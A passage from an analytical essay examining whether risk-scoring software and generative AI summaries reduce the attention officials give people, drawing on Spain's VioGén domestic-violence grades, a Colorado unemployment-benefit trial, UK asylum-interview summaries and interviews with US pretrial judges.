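That may be true, but the acceptance rate isn't enough to show it. As in the opening example of 1,000 cases, officers who accept 95 percent of grades could be correcting every grade that is too low or only a few of them, depending on how many there are. In Spain, officers also can't reject a grade for being too high, so the rate doesn't reflect errors of that kind.

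The rate may also leave out some disagreements. Under the current rules, officers can complete the initial form as often as they need to within 72 hours, before sending the police report to the court. Only the last version goes into the report. An officer who thinks a low grade is wrong could call a neighbour and change a "not known" to a "yes", or decide that a threat was very serious after all. If the software then calculates a medium grade and she accepts it, the final record shows agreement even though she changed the result. She may have listened more carefully than colleagues who simply overrode the grade.

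An override doesn't prove that the officer paid attention, either. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) appears to describe the same case as The Local. In this account, the software calculated a low risk, and the officers changed it to negligible without inquiring further. The New York Times instead reports that VioGén itself rated the risk to Stefany González Escarraman, apparently the same woman, as negligible. If del Pozo Pérez is right, the officers paid too little attention to both the woman and the software. But the 2020 guide would not have allowed them to lower the grade. The rule may have been different in 2016, the officers may have changed the answers on the form, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

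Changes in the grades over time provide some better evidence that officers defer to the software. According to Eticas, the share of active cases with the lowest grade fell from 68 percent at the end of 2015 to 45 percent in 2021, while the share graded medium rose from 6 to 12 percent. The ministry changed the form and the calculation between those years. If officers accepted about 95 percent of grades throughout, many of them probably accepted different grades for similar women. That would be odd if they had been reaching their own conclusions and happened to agree with the software. But the mix of women reporting violence may also have changed, and the officials who spoke to the New York Times may have been repeating the 2014 figure.

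Eticas also cites Estévez Mendoza (2020), who observed that officers relied more on the automatic grade when the pandemic increased their workload. This fits the theory that people follow tools to save effort. Without knowing how often Spanish officers agree with grades they haven't seen, nobody can tell how much of the 95 percent is independent agreement. Such a figure exists for the Dane County judge, who matched 70 percent of the hidden recommendations.

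### When accepting takes seconds

Review times can prove more than acceptance rates, provided they include all the time the official had to learn about the case. If she averages *t* minutes per case and each file takes at least *m* minutes to read, the share of files she reads in full is at most *t*/*m*. For example, if she averages half a minute and a file takes at least five minutes, she reads at most one file in ten in full, whatever her acceptance rate.

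The limit applies to reading the whole file, so she might still have looked at one decisive page in every case. Some decisions also need very little reading, and an official may see within a few seconds that a claimant has applied to the wrong office. A short time is therefore strong evidence of inattention only if the decision depends on something she couldn't have learned so quickly, such as whether the claimant's explanation is believable.

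The time an officer takes to accept a VioGén grade may not reflect how much attention the officer gave the woman making the complaint. AlgorithmWatch reports that making a complaint takes at least a couple of hours, so an officer who accepts the grade three seconds after it appears may already have spent hours listening to her. Three seconds would be much stronger evidence of inattention if a judge or supervisor were opening the case for the first time.

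A long interview doesn't prove that the police paid attention. They interviewed González Escarraman for about five hours before she received the lowest risk grade. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid reported that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The police report noted that she was tired and wanted to finish the interview and go home. The software graded her risk as low, and the police accepted the grade. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours and administrators at her children's school told the New York Times that the police hadn't interviewed them.

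A "no" on the form can't show whether the woman denied something, was too frightened to mention it or never heard the question. One woman told the New York Times that her grade rose from low to extreme only after a specialist lawyer helped her give a full account. Neither the length of the interview nor a log showing that the officer had completed every field would reveal that problem.

### Ninety-eight homicides

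The New York Times examined reports from a Spanish judicial agency that gave the VioGén risk grades of 98 women who were later killed. The software had rated 55 of them, or 56 percent, at negligible or low risk. The tool's error rate can't be calculated from this sample because it includes only women who were killed.

One reason is that it leaves out every woman who survived. Suppose that 100,000 women report violence, that men later kill 30 of them, and that 17 of the 30 had a negligible or low grade. This matches the 56 percent in the judicial reports. What it means for the tool depends on how many women received each grade:

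| Share of all women with a negligible or low grade | Killed after a negligible or low grade | Killed after a higher grade |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 17 of 83,000 (1 in 4,900) | 13 of 17,000 (1 in 1,300) |
| 20% | 17 of 20,000 (1 in 1,200) | 13 of 80,000 (1 in 6,200) |

In the first row, women with higher grades are nearly four times as likely to be killed as the others, so the tool has identified a group in greater danger. In the second row, women with higher grades are less likely to be killed than the others, and the police would do better to reverse the grades. Someone who looked only at the women who died would see 56 percent in both rows.

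The first row is closer to Spain, where 83 percent of active cases had one of the two lowest grades in 2024 and about 0.03 percent of women were killed after an assessment. The comparison is rough because the 98 deaths appear in reports from 2010 to 2022, and the grades of active cases differ from those given at a first interview. In 2015, the share of active cases with the two lowest grades was 94 percent. At that share, women with higher grades would have been more than ten times as likely to be killed as the others. They also received more protection, which may have saved some of them and made the grades look less accurate.

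According to a leaked judicial document cited by AlgorithmWatch, 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had one of the two lowest grades. That is 93 percent, almost exactly the share of active cases with those grades a year later. On those numbers, the grades identified the women who would be killed no better than chance, although 15 deaths are too few to show much.

A death after a low grade doesn't prove that the grade was a mistake, because "low" describes a probability. In the first row of the table, 4,899 of every 4,900 women with a negligible or low grade survive. The death also doesn't prove that the officer was inattentive. The failure to interview Hemid's neighbours suggests a thin investigation, but reporters looked into it because she had died, and the police may skip the same steps in many cases that end without further violence. To measure officers'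 attention, an investigator would have to draw files at random and look for warning signs that the officers could have found but missed.

### The ministry's defence, and the tool's accuracy

The Interior Ministry objected to the New York Times's analysis because some of the women died more than a year after their first assessment and others were killed by a different partner. Both objections are reasonable, since an officer can't be expected to foresee a relationship that hasn't begun. But the ministry declined to disclose the grades of all 247 women killed since 2007 after an assessment. Those grades, along with the dates and the number of women given each grade, would have allowed a better test.

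More broadly, the ministry argues that VioGén has made women safer, and says repeat attacks have fallen from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent. A Guardia Civil commander in Seville said that about 20 new cases arrive every day and that the system helps his teams decide which are most urgent. AlgorithmWatch reports that police tracking a man graded as high risk saw him heading quickly for the woman's home and arrived in time to stop him suffocating her.

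The fall in repeat attacks is weak evidence that the software works. Spain passed a broad law against gender violence in 2004 and introduced protective measures along with the grades, so these changes could have caused much of the fall. The police can't ethically leave a group of women unassessed for comparison. Juanjo Medina, a researcher who has studied VioGén, told the New York Times that its effectiveness remains unclear. If the grades save lives, they may do so by sending patrols to the right homes, without making officers listen more closely at the first interview.

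Tests of the tool's accuracy are a little more informative. In a 2017 study described by AlgorithmWatch, López Ossorio and his team reported that VioGén had an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.658 and 0.8. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who was attacked again had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who wasn't. VioGén therefore put roughly a fifth to a third of such pairs in the wrong order, where a coin toss would get half wrong and a perfect tool none. That leaves many errors that an attentive officer might correct, if she can recognise them.

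Eticas points out that most studies of VioGén come from people who helped to develop it. The developers of the version introduced after 2015 followed 3,907 women for five to seven months, built the model on 60 percent of them and tested it on the rest. Splitting the sample guards against a model that fits only the cases used to build it, but it doesn't detect unreported violence or measure how accurate the grade is when a tired officer fills in the form at night.

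The tool may also be less accurate for some women. Martínez, García and colleagues found that women born abroad were heavily over-represented among those killed after reporting violence, and worried that VioGén was underestimating the danger to them. This sample has the same limitation as the 98 homicides, because women born abroad might face greater danger whatever their grades. But an officer who shares no language with a woman will struggle to fill in the form accurately, and any misunderstanding will affect the grade the officer then sees.

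The ministry's figures on repeat harm avoid this limitation because they count all the women with a given grade. About 8 percent of those graded negligible and 14 percent of those graded low later reported further harm. The two grades are in the right order, but 14 percent is close to the 15 percent that the ministry gives for all cases. If those two figures are comparable, "low" meant roughly average risk among women who had gone to the police. An officer who took "low" in its everyday sense would have underestimated the danger, even though the grade was accurate on the tool's own scale.

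Many women may also have received little expert attention without the software. The 2004 law called for teams that included psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors, but AlgorithmWatch reports that cuts after the 2008 financial crisis meant far fewer were created. In 2017, the Guardia Civil had 654 officers in its specialist teams for women and children, far fewer than one per police station. If the alternative to VioGén is an untrained officer with no list of warning signs, the form may increase the attention a woman receives on the first night. Her grade then determines how much she receives over the following months.

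### The grade in court

The police send the grade to the prosecutor and the judge, who can order the man to stay away. A second decision-maker can then notice something the officer missed. But a judge who sees a low grade may assume the officer has already examined the danger, while the officer may have accepted the grade believing a judge would look at the case the next day.

A judge refused González Escarraman a restraining order, citing the VioGén grade and her husband's lack of a criminal record. In 2018, another woman, whom AlgorithmWatch calls Itziar P., gave the police recordings in which her husband said, "We will all end up dead and me in jail." The software graded her risk as low. She asked a court to stop him from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because of the grade, and seven months later her husband killed both girls.

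The software had calculated the risk that the man would attack Itziar P. again, but the judge had to decide whether the girls were safe with him. According to her lawyer, the forms weren't changed to cover danger to children until after her case. A grade that was accurate for the mother could therefore have misled the judge about the girls. The recordings were more relevant to the decision, but the published account doesn't show how much weight the judge gave them.

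Judges don't always follow the risk score. Hemid's was low, but she got a restraining order within a few days. Her husband largely ignored it. Her brother-in-law said he then asked her court-appointed lawyer for help and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score".

Under the 2025 rules, the court receives the grade and a report that lists every indicator as present, absent or not known. The report also warns the judge if the software classifies the case as potentially lethal or a child as at risk. The list could help a judge notice that the officer had left half the form unanswered. But it reduces the woman's account to categories, so the judge has to read the rest of the police report to learn what she said. After a routine reassessment, the police tell the court the result only if the grade has risen, so a judge won't automatically learn that it has stayed low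 for months while the woman kept asking for help.

### The 2025 overhaul

In January 2025, the Spanish government announced a new version, VioGén 2, and the new rules took effect on 30 June. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that officials described it as a long-planned update. Police now have to enter more information about each woman, which officials expect will make the grades more accurate. Whether police also pay more attention to her will depend on whether they get the information by listening or by working through a longer list.

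The new rules require officers to tell the woman her grade and the most important indicators in her case, and to keep proof that they have done so. This gives her a chance to point out any wrong answer the officer entered. The rules also leave the final decision to the officer, even if the officer disagrees with the software. But the officer sees the software's grade before choosing one, so the records won't show what the officer would have decided without it.

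The software can no longer grade a woman's risk as "negligible". The ministry acknowledged that the label was hard to reconcile with later attacks, some of them serious, on women who had received it. The lowest grade is now "low", which the rules define as roughly the risk to the average victim.

This change will also affect the acceptance rate. An officer who raised a woman's grade from negligible to low used to be overriding the software, but now she would start at low, so the officer would have nothing to override. If a fifth of the old overrides were of this kind, an acceptance rate of 95 percent would rise to 96 percent even though officers listened just as much as before.

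## Pilots of generative AI that reads files and drafts questions

Generative AI, software that writes new text, can shorten a fifty-page interview to a brief summary or draft the questions that a benefit office sends to a claimant. An official who uses it may know a person mainly through what the software wrote, whereas a Spanish officer who accepts a low VioGén grade has usually just spent hours with the woman it concerns.

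A summary is easier to mistake for a person's own account than a risk score is, because a score obviously leaves out nearly everything about the person. Suppose an asylum seeker gives two dates for her arrest and explains on page 31 of her file that soldiers arrested her twice. If the summary includes both dates but omits the explanation, she looks unreliable, and someone reading only the summary can't tell that she explained the two dates.

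Omissions also take a long time to find. A caseworker can check a statement in the summary by finding one passage in the transcript, but to check that nothing important is missing, she has to read the whole transcript, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save. Counting overrides doesn't reveal omissions either, because caseworkers can only reject sentences that are in the summary.

### Drafting questions in Colorado

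When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefit, an official called an adjudicator decides whether the person had earned enough and lost the job through no fault of their own. The former employer gives its side on a standard form. If the two accounts conflict or leave something unclear, the adjudicator sends questions to the claimant, the employer or both. For example, if a claimant who quit mentions staffing and safety problems in passing, the adjudicator has to find out whether those problems legally count as a good reason for quitting.

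*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool the researchers built for this step with the state and federal labour departments. Many adjudicators had been copying questions from their own lists and editing them to fit each claim. The tool suggests topics based on the two accounts, such as "employer's response to COVID-19 concerns". The adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions, and the tool then drafts questions that she can edit, delete or add to. Both accounts stay on the screen, so she can still read the claimant's words, but the tool suggests which parts to ask about.

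Claimants' data had to stay inside the state's secure system, so the researchers used LLaMA-3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024 and that anyone can run on their own computers. They used 46,000 examples from the work of some of Colorado's most experienced adjudicators to train it to draft questions. Much stronger models of this kind have appeared since.

Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator received ten claims a week and had the tool every other week, with the starting order assigned at random. Four adjudicators worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without. They produced 788 sets of questions, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted midway. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them.

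The tool saved an average of 4 seconds per draft, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.8). A rough calculation from that *p*-value suggests that an average saving of more than a minute is unlikely. Adjudicators chose to ask further questions in 87 percent of claims whether or not they had the tool. When they did, they asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it, a difference too large to put down to chance. The reviewers had no clear preference between the two sets of drafts (*p* = 0.37).

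The extra half a question is weak evidence that adjudicators paid more attention, because the software may have supplied it. For a claimant, it could mean another chance to explain or only more paperwork. The trial can't show which, because Colorado had already decided these claims and nobody answered the new questions.

### What the adjudicators added

The trial partly tests whether the tool causes omissions. If the suggested topics had made adjudicators overlook issues they would have spotted alone, the reviewers should have preferred the drafts written without the tool, but on average they didn't. The tool could still have caused serious omissions in a few claims, or omissions that the reviewers also missed.

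Adjudicators left the tool's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time and discarded it 1 percent of the time. Magesh and colleagues see little sign of automation bias in this. The reviewers' judgment is better evidence than the 22 percent, which is a kind of acceptance rate. The reviewers strongly preferred drafts that an adjudicator had worked on to drafts straight from the tool, so the adjudicators must have noticed things in the claims that the tool had handled badly or missed.

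The adjudicators' comments suggest why the tool saved so little time. In easy claims, it quickly confirmed that there was little to ask. In complicated claims, it saved them drafting time, but they used that time to edit the questions to focus on what mattered most. All eight called the tool useful, but only half thought it saved them time. An agency that relied on a satisfaction survey would have judged the tool much more favorably than one that ran the trial.

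The reviewers also compared some drafts with the questions that Colorado had actually sent to claimants and employers in these cases:

| Draft compared with the questions actually sent | Reviewers preferred the draft | Reviewers preferred the questions sent | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 54% | 31% | 90 |
| Trial adjudicator without the tool | 56% | 26% | 105 |

Magesh and colleagues emphasise the first row and write that the tool "significantly outperformed" past practice, although the *p*-value in that row is 0.1. The second row is at least as interesting because it shows that adjudicators in the trial, working without any AI, wrote better questions than the office had sent.

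The researchers offer three explanations. The participants may have been better than average, since the agency chose them for their interest, their availability and their managers' confidence in them. They may have worked more carefully because they had no backlog and could see all the relevant information on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. If the second explanation is right, the agency could improve its questions as much by giving adjudicators more time and a better interface as by giving them AI. The trial would also be weak evidence of how adjudicators would use the tool under pressure, when they would be most tempted to leave a draft unedited.

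Magesh and colleagues conclude that the tool performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions. That seems generous, because the reviewers preferred the trial adjudicators' unaided drafts to the tool's. But the tool may help people who tend to miss things. Two adjudicators, whose unaided drafts were worse than their colleagues', said it often suggested topics they might have overlooked. They asked 1.1 more questions on average with the tool, and the reviewers strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it.

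Two people are too few to show that the tool would make an office more consistent. The result also doesn't show what would happen to new staff who had the tool from their first day. They might learn from its suggestions which topics to look for, or never learn to find them alone.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools at the UK ministry that decides asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of an asylum seeker's interview, which can be 50 pages or longer. The other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the claimant's country by finding and summarising the ministry's own country reports.

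The summary pilot ran for two eight-week periods in 2024. Caseworkers with summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group logged 95. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. In the search pilot later that year, the tool saved about 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

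Before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists checked them all and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested only vetted summaries, and it can't show how well caseworkers would have caught the errors in the ones that were removed.

The ministry checked a sample of decisions from both groups and found that similar proportions passed. It doesn't give the sample size, and its quality checks may not be precise enough to detect a modest effect. Tuckett (2026), the borders inspector, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* that senior caseworkers also check the technical specialists' work. In the year to March 2025, the senior caseworkers rated as satisfactory only 28 percent of the work on decisions that they checked.

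None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed after the summary pilot felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is some evidence that they didn't knowingly treat a summary as a recommendation. But the interviews are little help in judging whether omissions from the summaries affected decisions, because caseworkers can't report the effect of a sentence they never saw.

Of the 26 users surveyed, about six (23 percent) were not fully confident in the summaries, a finding critics often cite. Some distrust may be useful if it leads caseworkers to read the transcript. In the same survey, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it gave them the right amount of information.

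### Where the 23 minutes come from

*Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament in April 2026, states that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes specific to a claimant before deciding. If caseworkers had read every transcript exactly as before, reading the summary as well would have taken them longer. They must have stopped doing some part of the work or done it faster.

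Caseworkers may have stopped rereading files. The ministry designed the summaries partly to help them get back into a case, and users described the summaries as a refresher. In Tuckett's 2025 survey, 73 percent of caseworkers said their unit often or always used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the case. A caseworker who did the interview may still remember an explanation that the summary omits, but a colleague who takes over the case will not.

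Another possibility is that the summaries helped people find the right passage. A Home Office spokesperson described the tools as helping staff navigate interview records, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). But the summaries in the pilot didn't show where in the transcript their information came from, and some caseworkers said that was why the summaries saved little time.

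Caseworkers could also have read the whole transcript faster because they already knew the outline. Knowing it might help them follow a confusing story, but it might also make them overlook whatever doesn't fit, like the participants in the space-capsule experiments who looked at contradictory readings without taking them in.

Caseworkers could instead have skipped parts of the transcript. The average time of 49 minutes doesn't show whether they did, because it is enough to read 50 pages at about a page a minute or to read half of them carefully. The ministry relied on caseworkers' own records of their time, not on a log of the pages they opened.

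Some of the 23 minutes may not be a real saving. The evaluation doesn't report that the ministry assigned caseworkers to the groups at random. It also excluded pilot cases with faulty summaries, which may have had unusually long or muddled transcripts. Suppose these made up 9 percent of cases and took 140 minutes each to review. Removing them from a group that averaged 72 minutes would lower its average to about 65, so the exclusion alone would account for about 7 of the 23 minutes. Counting the time specialists spent checking summaries would reduce the saving further.

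The same question applies less strongly to the search tool, because it summarises country reports rather than anything the claimant said. If it saves a caseworker 12 minutes before an interview, she could use them to think about what to ask. But country information can also determine whether she believes the answers. The ministry says users still have to open the full reports. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, objects that a caseworker who relies on the tool is reading summaries of reports that are themselves summaries.

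### A duty to read and a duty to compare

Critics and the ministry are partly addressing different questions. Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, that caseworkers don't have to verify the tools' output against the source. This is compatible with the minister's answer. A caseworker could read the transcript, read the summary a few days later, and write her decision from the summary, all without breaking the rule or comparing the two.

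The ministry says that trained caseworkers decide claims and that the tools can't. Norris adds that quality checkers ask whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted. But they may have to infer this from the decision. If the decision mentions details from the interview, the caseworker could have taken them from either the transcript or the summary.

Tony Vaughan, a Labour MP and barrister, insists that AI can't replace reading all the documents, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. The minister's rule is the same, but they disagree about whether caseworkers will follow it when a shorter document is available. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, assumes that they won't, and writes that the summary is what the caseworker "actually reads". The published figures don't show whether this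 is true.

Illingworth also notes that claimants can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary. The claimant is the person most likely to notice that her explanation is missing. Three barristers made this argument in an opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that they think it is probably unlawful not to tell claimants about the tools, and that claimants are entitled to see the summaries. They also warn of a "significant risk" that caseworkers who rely on summaries will overlook relevant evidence. The opinion could support legal challenges, but it is advice to a campaign group, not a court ruling.

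Showing claimants their summaries would be an easy way to find some of the omissions. Many claimants would need an interpreter or a lawyer to check the text, and some would add to their story as well as correct errors, which would give the caseworker another document to read.

### Since the rollout

The search tool reached all asylum caseworkers by July 2025, and the summary tool became operational in April 2026. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the Home Office had stopped testing the search tool by August. It did check 203 of the summaries that the summary tool produced between April and July.

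Forty-five of the 203 summaries, or 22 percent, failed a first assessment. At a second stage, 30 of 56 failed. Open Rights Group divides the 30 by 203 to get a failure rate of 15 percent, but the right figure depends on how the ministry chose the 56. If they included all 45 that failed at first, the second stage may have cleared some of those, and 15 percent could be the final rate. If all 56 had passed the first assessment, then 75 of the 203, or 37 percent, failed at one stage or the other.

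Either rate is higher than the 9 percent in the pilot, but the comparison is unreliable because the criteria for failing a summary are unclear and may be stricter than the pilot's. A summary might fail for omitting a surname as well as for omitting an account of torture.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* criticises the ministry for checking only 0.3 percent of summaries. If the ministry chose the 203 summaries at random, they are enough to estimate the first-stage failure rate, 22 percent, to within about six points. But checking so few leaves claimants with very little protection. Open Rights Group estimates that there were 70,000 cases in those months. If 22 percent of their summaries were faulty, caseworkers received about 15,000 faulty summaries, and the checkers found 45 of them. In the pilot, specialists had checked every summary first, so the pilot's results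 on speed and quality may not apply to the tool as it is used now.

The software may also have changed. According to Illingworth, the ministry has published no document that names the model. Open Rights Group identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o, whereas Computing and Bot Mutiny call it GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. A newer language model would probably omit less, but it would also give caseworkers less reason to open the transcript, as in Dell'Acqua's model. Caseworkers might then be less likely to notice when a claimant's summary was still wrong.

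There is no sign yet that the time saved has led to more decisions. EIN reports Open Rights Group's calculation that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025. The average wait between interview and decision was 29 percent longer. Staffing, priorities and the mix of cases also affect these figures, so they don't show that the tools slowed anyone down. For example, an office that starts to clear its oldest cases will report longer waits. Caseworkers could also be deciding fewer cases because they are reading more carefully, which the figures don't measure.

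The inspectorate may look into the pilots. In October 2026, Bot Mutiny relayed a WIRED report that the inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing its topics for the following year. The inspectorate wouldn't confirm which topics it was considering. The Home Office said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

### How closely officials listened before

Tuckett's inspection ran from June to December 2025, before the rollout of the summary tool, and gives a rare picture of how much attention caseworkers had been giving asylum seekers. The standard interview was supposed to last two hours, which about four in five caseworkers thought was too short to be thorough. Inspectors found files in which caseworkers had asked applicants to limit their answers or had barely explored important facts. They also found signs that semi-scripted interview guides led caseworkers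 to listen less. The Home Office disputes part of this and says that since November 2024 interviews could last up to three hours if necessary.

Lack of attention didn't always hurt the claimant. An internal team reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence to support a decision.

Interviewers may therefore have been giving people less attention than the two-hour standard suggests, even before a tool could reduce it. A better summary would also have limited benefit, because software cannot recover an answer that the interviewer cut short. The 23 minutes saved would do the most good in the interview itself, where they would add almost a fifth to the standard two hours.

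Caseworkers have good reason to doubt they could use the saved time that way. In the inspector's survey, 84 percent said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2 percent said quality. The ministry had raised its productivity targets in July 2025 without a matching change for quality, so time saved on one transcript is likely to go to the next case.

The survey also asked caseworkers whether the AI tools they had used made them more productive. Of the 137 who gave an opinion, 40 percent agreed and 28 percent disagreed. This seems inconsistent with the average saving of 37 minutes per case from the search tool, which was by far the more widely used of the two official tools. But the question covered all AI tools, and 38 of the 252 respondents had used tools other than those two. Inspectors found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews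 and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. Nobody had vetted those outputs in a pilot, and an agency that studies only its approved tools will miss any effect that unapproved tools have.

### Taking notes while someone talks

Transcription software would change the conversation itself. It records a meeting, writes out what people said and often drafts a note for the file. Supporters of its use in social work and probation make the freed-time argument that staff who don't have to type can look at the person in front of them and listen.

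Studies of similar tools in medicine have had mixed results. Magesh and colleagues cite one in which AI-written clinical notes were longer and often better than doctors' own, but were prone to factual errors and didn't clearly save time. In other studies, doctors spent less time on documentation, but the effects on overall efficiency were mixed.

An evaluation would have to measure the conversation as well as the paperwork to test whether the person being judged gets more attention. It would also need to account for the effect of taking notes. A probation officer who writes her own notes has to decide what was important in the meeting, and she may think less about it if she only approves a draft.

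Unlike an asylum caseworker who takes over a colleague's file, she was in the room, so she may notice that something is missing if she reads the draft soon afterwards. Someone who reads the note a year later, when deciding whether to send the man back to prison, can't notice the omission unless the office has kept the full transcript.

British courts and tribunals are testing transcription too, and immigration judges are already allowed to use a restricted version of Copilot. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that Copilot can summarise the evidence, build a timeline and list the issues in dispute before a hearing. Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, says judges arrive better prepared as a result. Judges must not use it to analyse evidence, and they remain responsible for the judgment.

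Judges can also ask the software whether a draft decision has missed anything in the evidence or submissions. This could remind a judge of a forgotten argument. But if the software checks the draft against its own summaries instead of the full documents, it won't find anything the summaries left out. If the caseworker's summary left out an asylum seeker's explanation, the judge could miss it too on appeal, although the asylum seeker would have the chance to give it in person at a hearing.

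## Interviews with decision-makers and the people they judge

If a judge detains a man with a high risk score, the court's records can't show why. She may have stopped reading when she saw the score. She may have already decided to detain him and mentioned the score afterwards, or she may never have looked at it. All three judges would count equally towards the acceptance rate. Researchers who interview judges have heard accounts of all three, and they have different implications for attention. One way to compare them is to ask what would happen if the court withdrew the tool:

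| What the judge does with the score | Her decision without the tool | Her attention without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stops looking once she sees it | Might change | Might increase |
| Cites it for a view she has already formed | The same, with a different stated reason | The same |
| Ignores it | The same | The same |

Only the judge in the first row pays less attention to the defendant because of the tool.

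### When there is no time for the file

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges who decide whether to release people awaiting trial in four large American counties. They made up 44 percent of the judges assigned to these hearings. The interviews took place over Zoom between July 2022 and July 2023 and lasted 52 minutes on average. Esthappan also interviewed 46 prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the counties.

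A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown described two ways of using a score. When he has time, a high score sends him to the file to find out what produced it and whether he agrees. When he has just run into the courtroom unprepared, he opens the file, jumps to the number and uses it to guess whether the prosecutor will ask for detention. "I don't have time to go through all the file," he said. (As printed, he infers from a high score that the prosecutor probably won't ask, which is the reverse of what one would expect, so he may have misspoken.)

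The same score therefore led the judge to look harder on a quiet day and stop looking on a busy one. This fits Dell'Acqua's model, in which people examine fewer cases when examining them takes more effort. It doesn't fit Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt's argument that a machine can prompt more effort from people who are short of time, although one judge's account can't settle the matter.

Even on the busy day, the tool may not have reduced Judge Brown's attention to the defendant. Without a score, he would still have arrived unprepared. He might have read a page of the file, or he might have gone by the charge or waited to hear what the prosecutor wanted. The score reduces attention to the defendant only if it replaces something that required such attention.

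Another judge, Williams, found scores most useful when they were very high or very low. In Dell'Acqua's model, such scores make a judge sure enough to skip the file. But Williams said only that the scores gave her a baseline, and she may have read those files as closely as any others.

### A reason to give in public

Judge Hall told Esthappan that he sometimes uses the score to justify a decision that a victim opposes. If the victim wants the defendant locked up, Hall tells the court that a risk assessment guides him and that his job is to set a bond. Judge Miller recommended paying attention to the tool for "somebody that you're going to give" a recognizance bond, which is release on a promise to return. He seems to consult it when he is already inclined to release the person.

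In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by saying that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. Judges who departed from a score said so and added a brief remark about the case.

A judge who cites a score to justify a decision she made for other reasons may still have read the whole case file. But because she has given the wrong reason, the defendant's lawyer may use limited time to argue about a score that made no difference. Over the years, she might also read less. Smith wants judges to write reasons so that they engage with the person, but a judge can cite a score without knowing anything else about the defendant. Nobody in these interviews described reading less over time, although this would be hard to notice in oneself.

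Esthappan concludes that judges selectively cited scores to justify harsh decisions. Several had a motive to do so because they feared press coverage if someone they released later hurt a victim. But Judge Hall used the score to justify leniency. Esthappan acknowledges that the study didn't systematically measure the effect of scores on outcomes, so it can't show which use is more common.

Judge Garcia's cases show why a judge's departure from a score is poor evidence that she paid attention to the defendant. In her interview, she described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. His long record had given him a high score and a recommendation for strict conditions. She rejected the recommendation because she noticed his age and the small amount of the drug. Months later, Esthappan watched her decide six cases in half an hour. In the seventh, a public defender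 was arguing for release because the defendant had a low score, and she interrupted to order detention. The charge involved a gun with an extended magazine, a type of weapon she had called a "killing machine" in her interview.

Both times, she departed from the tool and considered something it had left out. But in the second case she cut off the defense lawyer, and she may have noticed nothing about the defendant except the weapon.

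### The story behind the number

DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021) interviewed judges for *The Intuitive-Override Model*, published in the journal *Federal Probation*. The judges worked in three cities that were early adopters of the PSA, the tool in the Dane County trial. The cities were on the East Coast, in the Midwest and on the West Coast, with populations from about 250,000 to a million. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes. The article doesn't give the number of judges, so readers can't tell how many people "most judges" refers to.

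The PSA adds up separate facts about a person, whereas the judges wanted to know how those facts were related. If a man had missed court several times, they wanted to know whether he was also addicted or mentally ill, since that would help them choose between detention, supervision and treatment. One judge said people repeatedly charged with public nuisance offences scored as very high risk. She thought detaining them was counterproductive and was inclined to override the recommendation.

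The judges who liked the PSA most said that it quickly summarised what they would have looked for anyway. One judge, making the freed-time argument from experience, said that on a busy day it helped to "zero-in on what can be done for each specific person". The researchers also watched hearings in each city, but they report only what judges told them, so there is no way to check how judges used the time they saved.

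One judge said her court had asked about defendants' jobs and ties to the community before it adopted the PSA, but no longer did. The court therefore paid somewhat less attention to defendants' particular circumstances. The judge considered this an improvement because those questions had made release less likely for people who were poor, unemployed or homeless, though a defendant with a steady job might disagree. DeMichele and colleagues add that the PSA was only one reason for the change.

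They also suggest that a score could act as a "speed bump" that makes judges question their first impressions, but they didn't test this. Judge Brown did what they hope for when he looked for the reasons behind a high score, but he said he skipped this step when he was in a hurry, which is when first impressions matter most.

### Two words on a form

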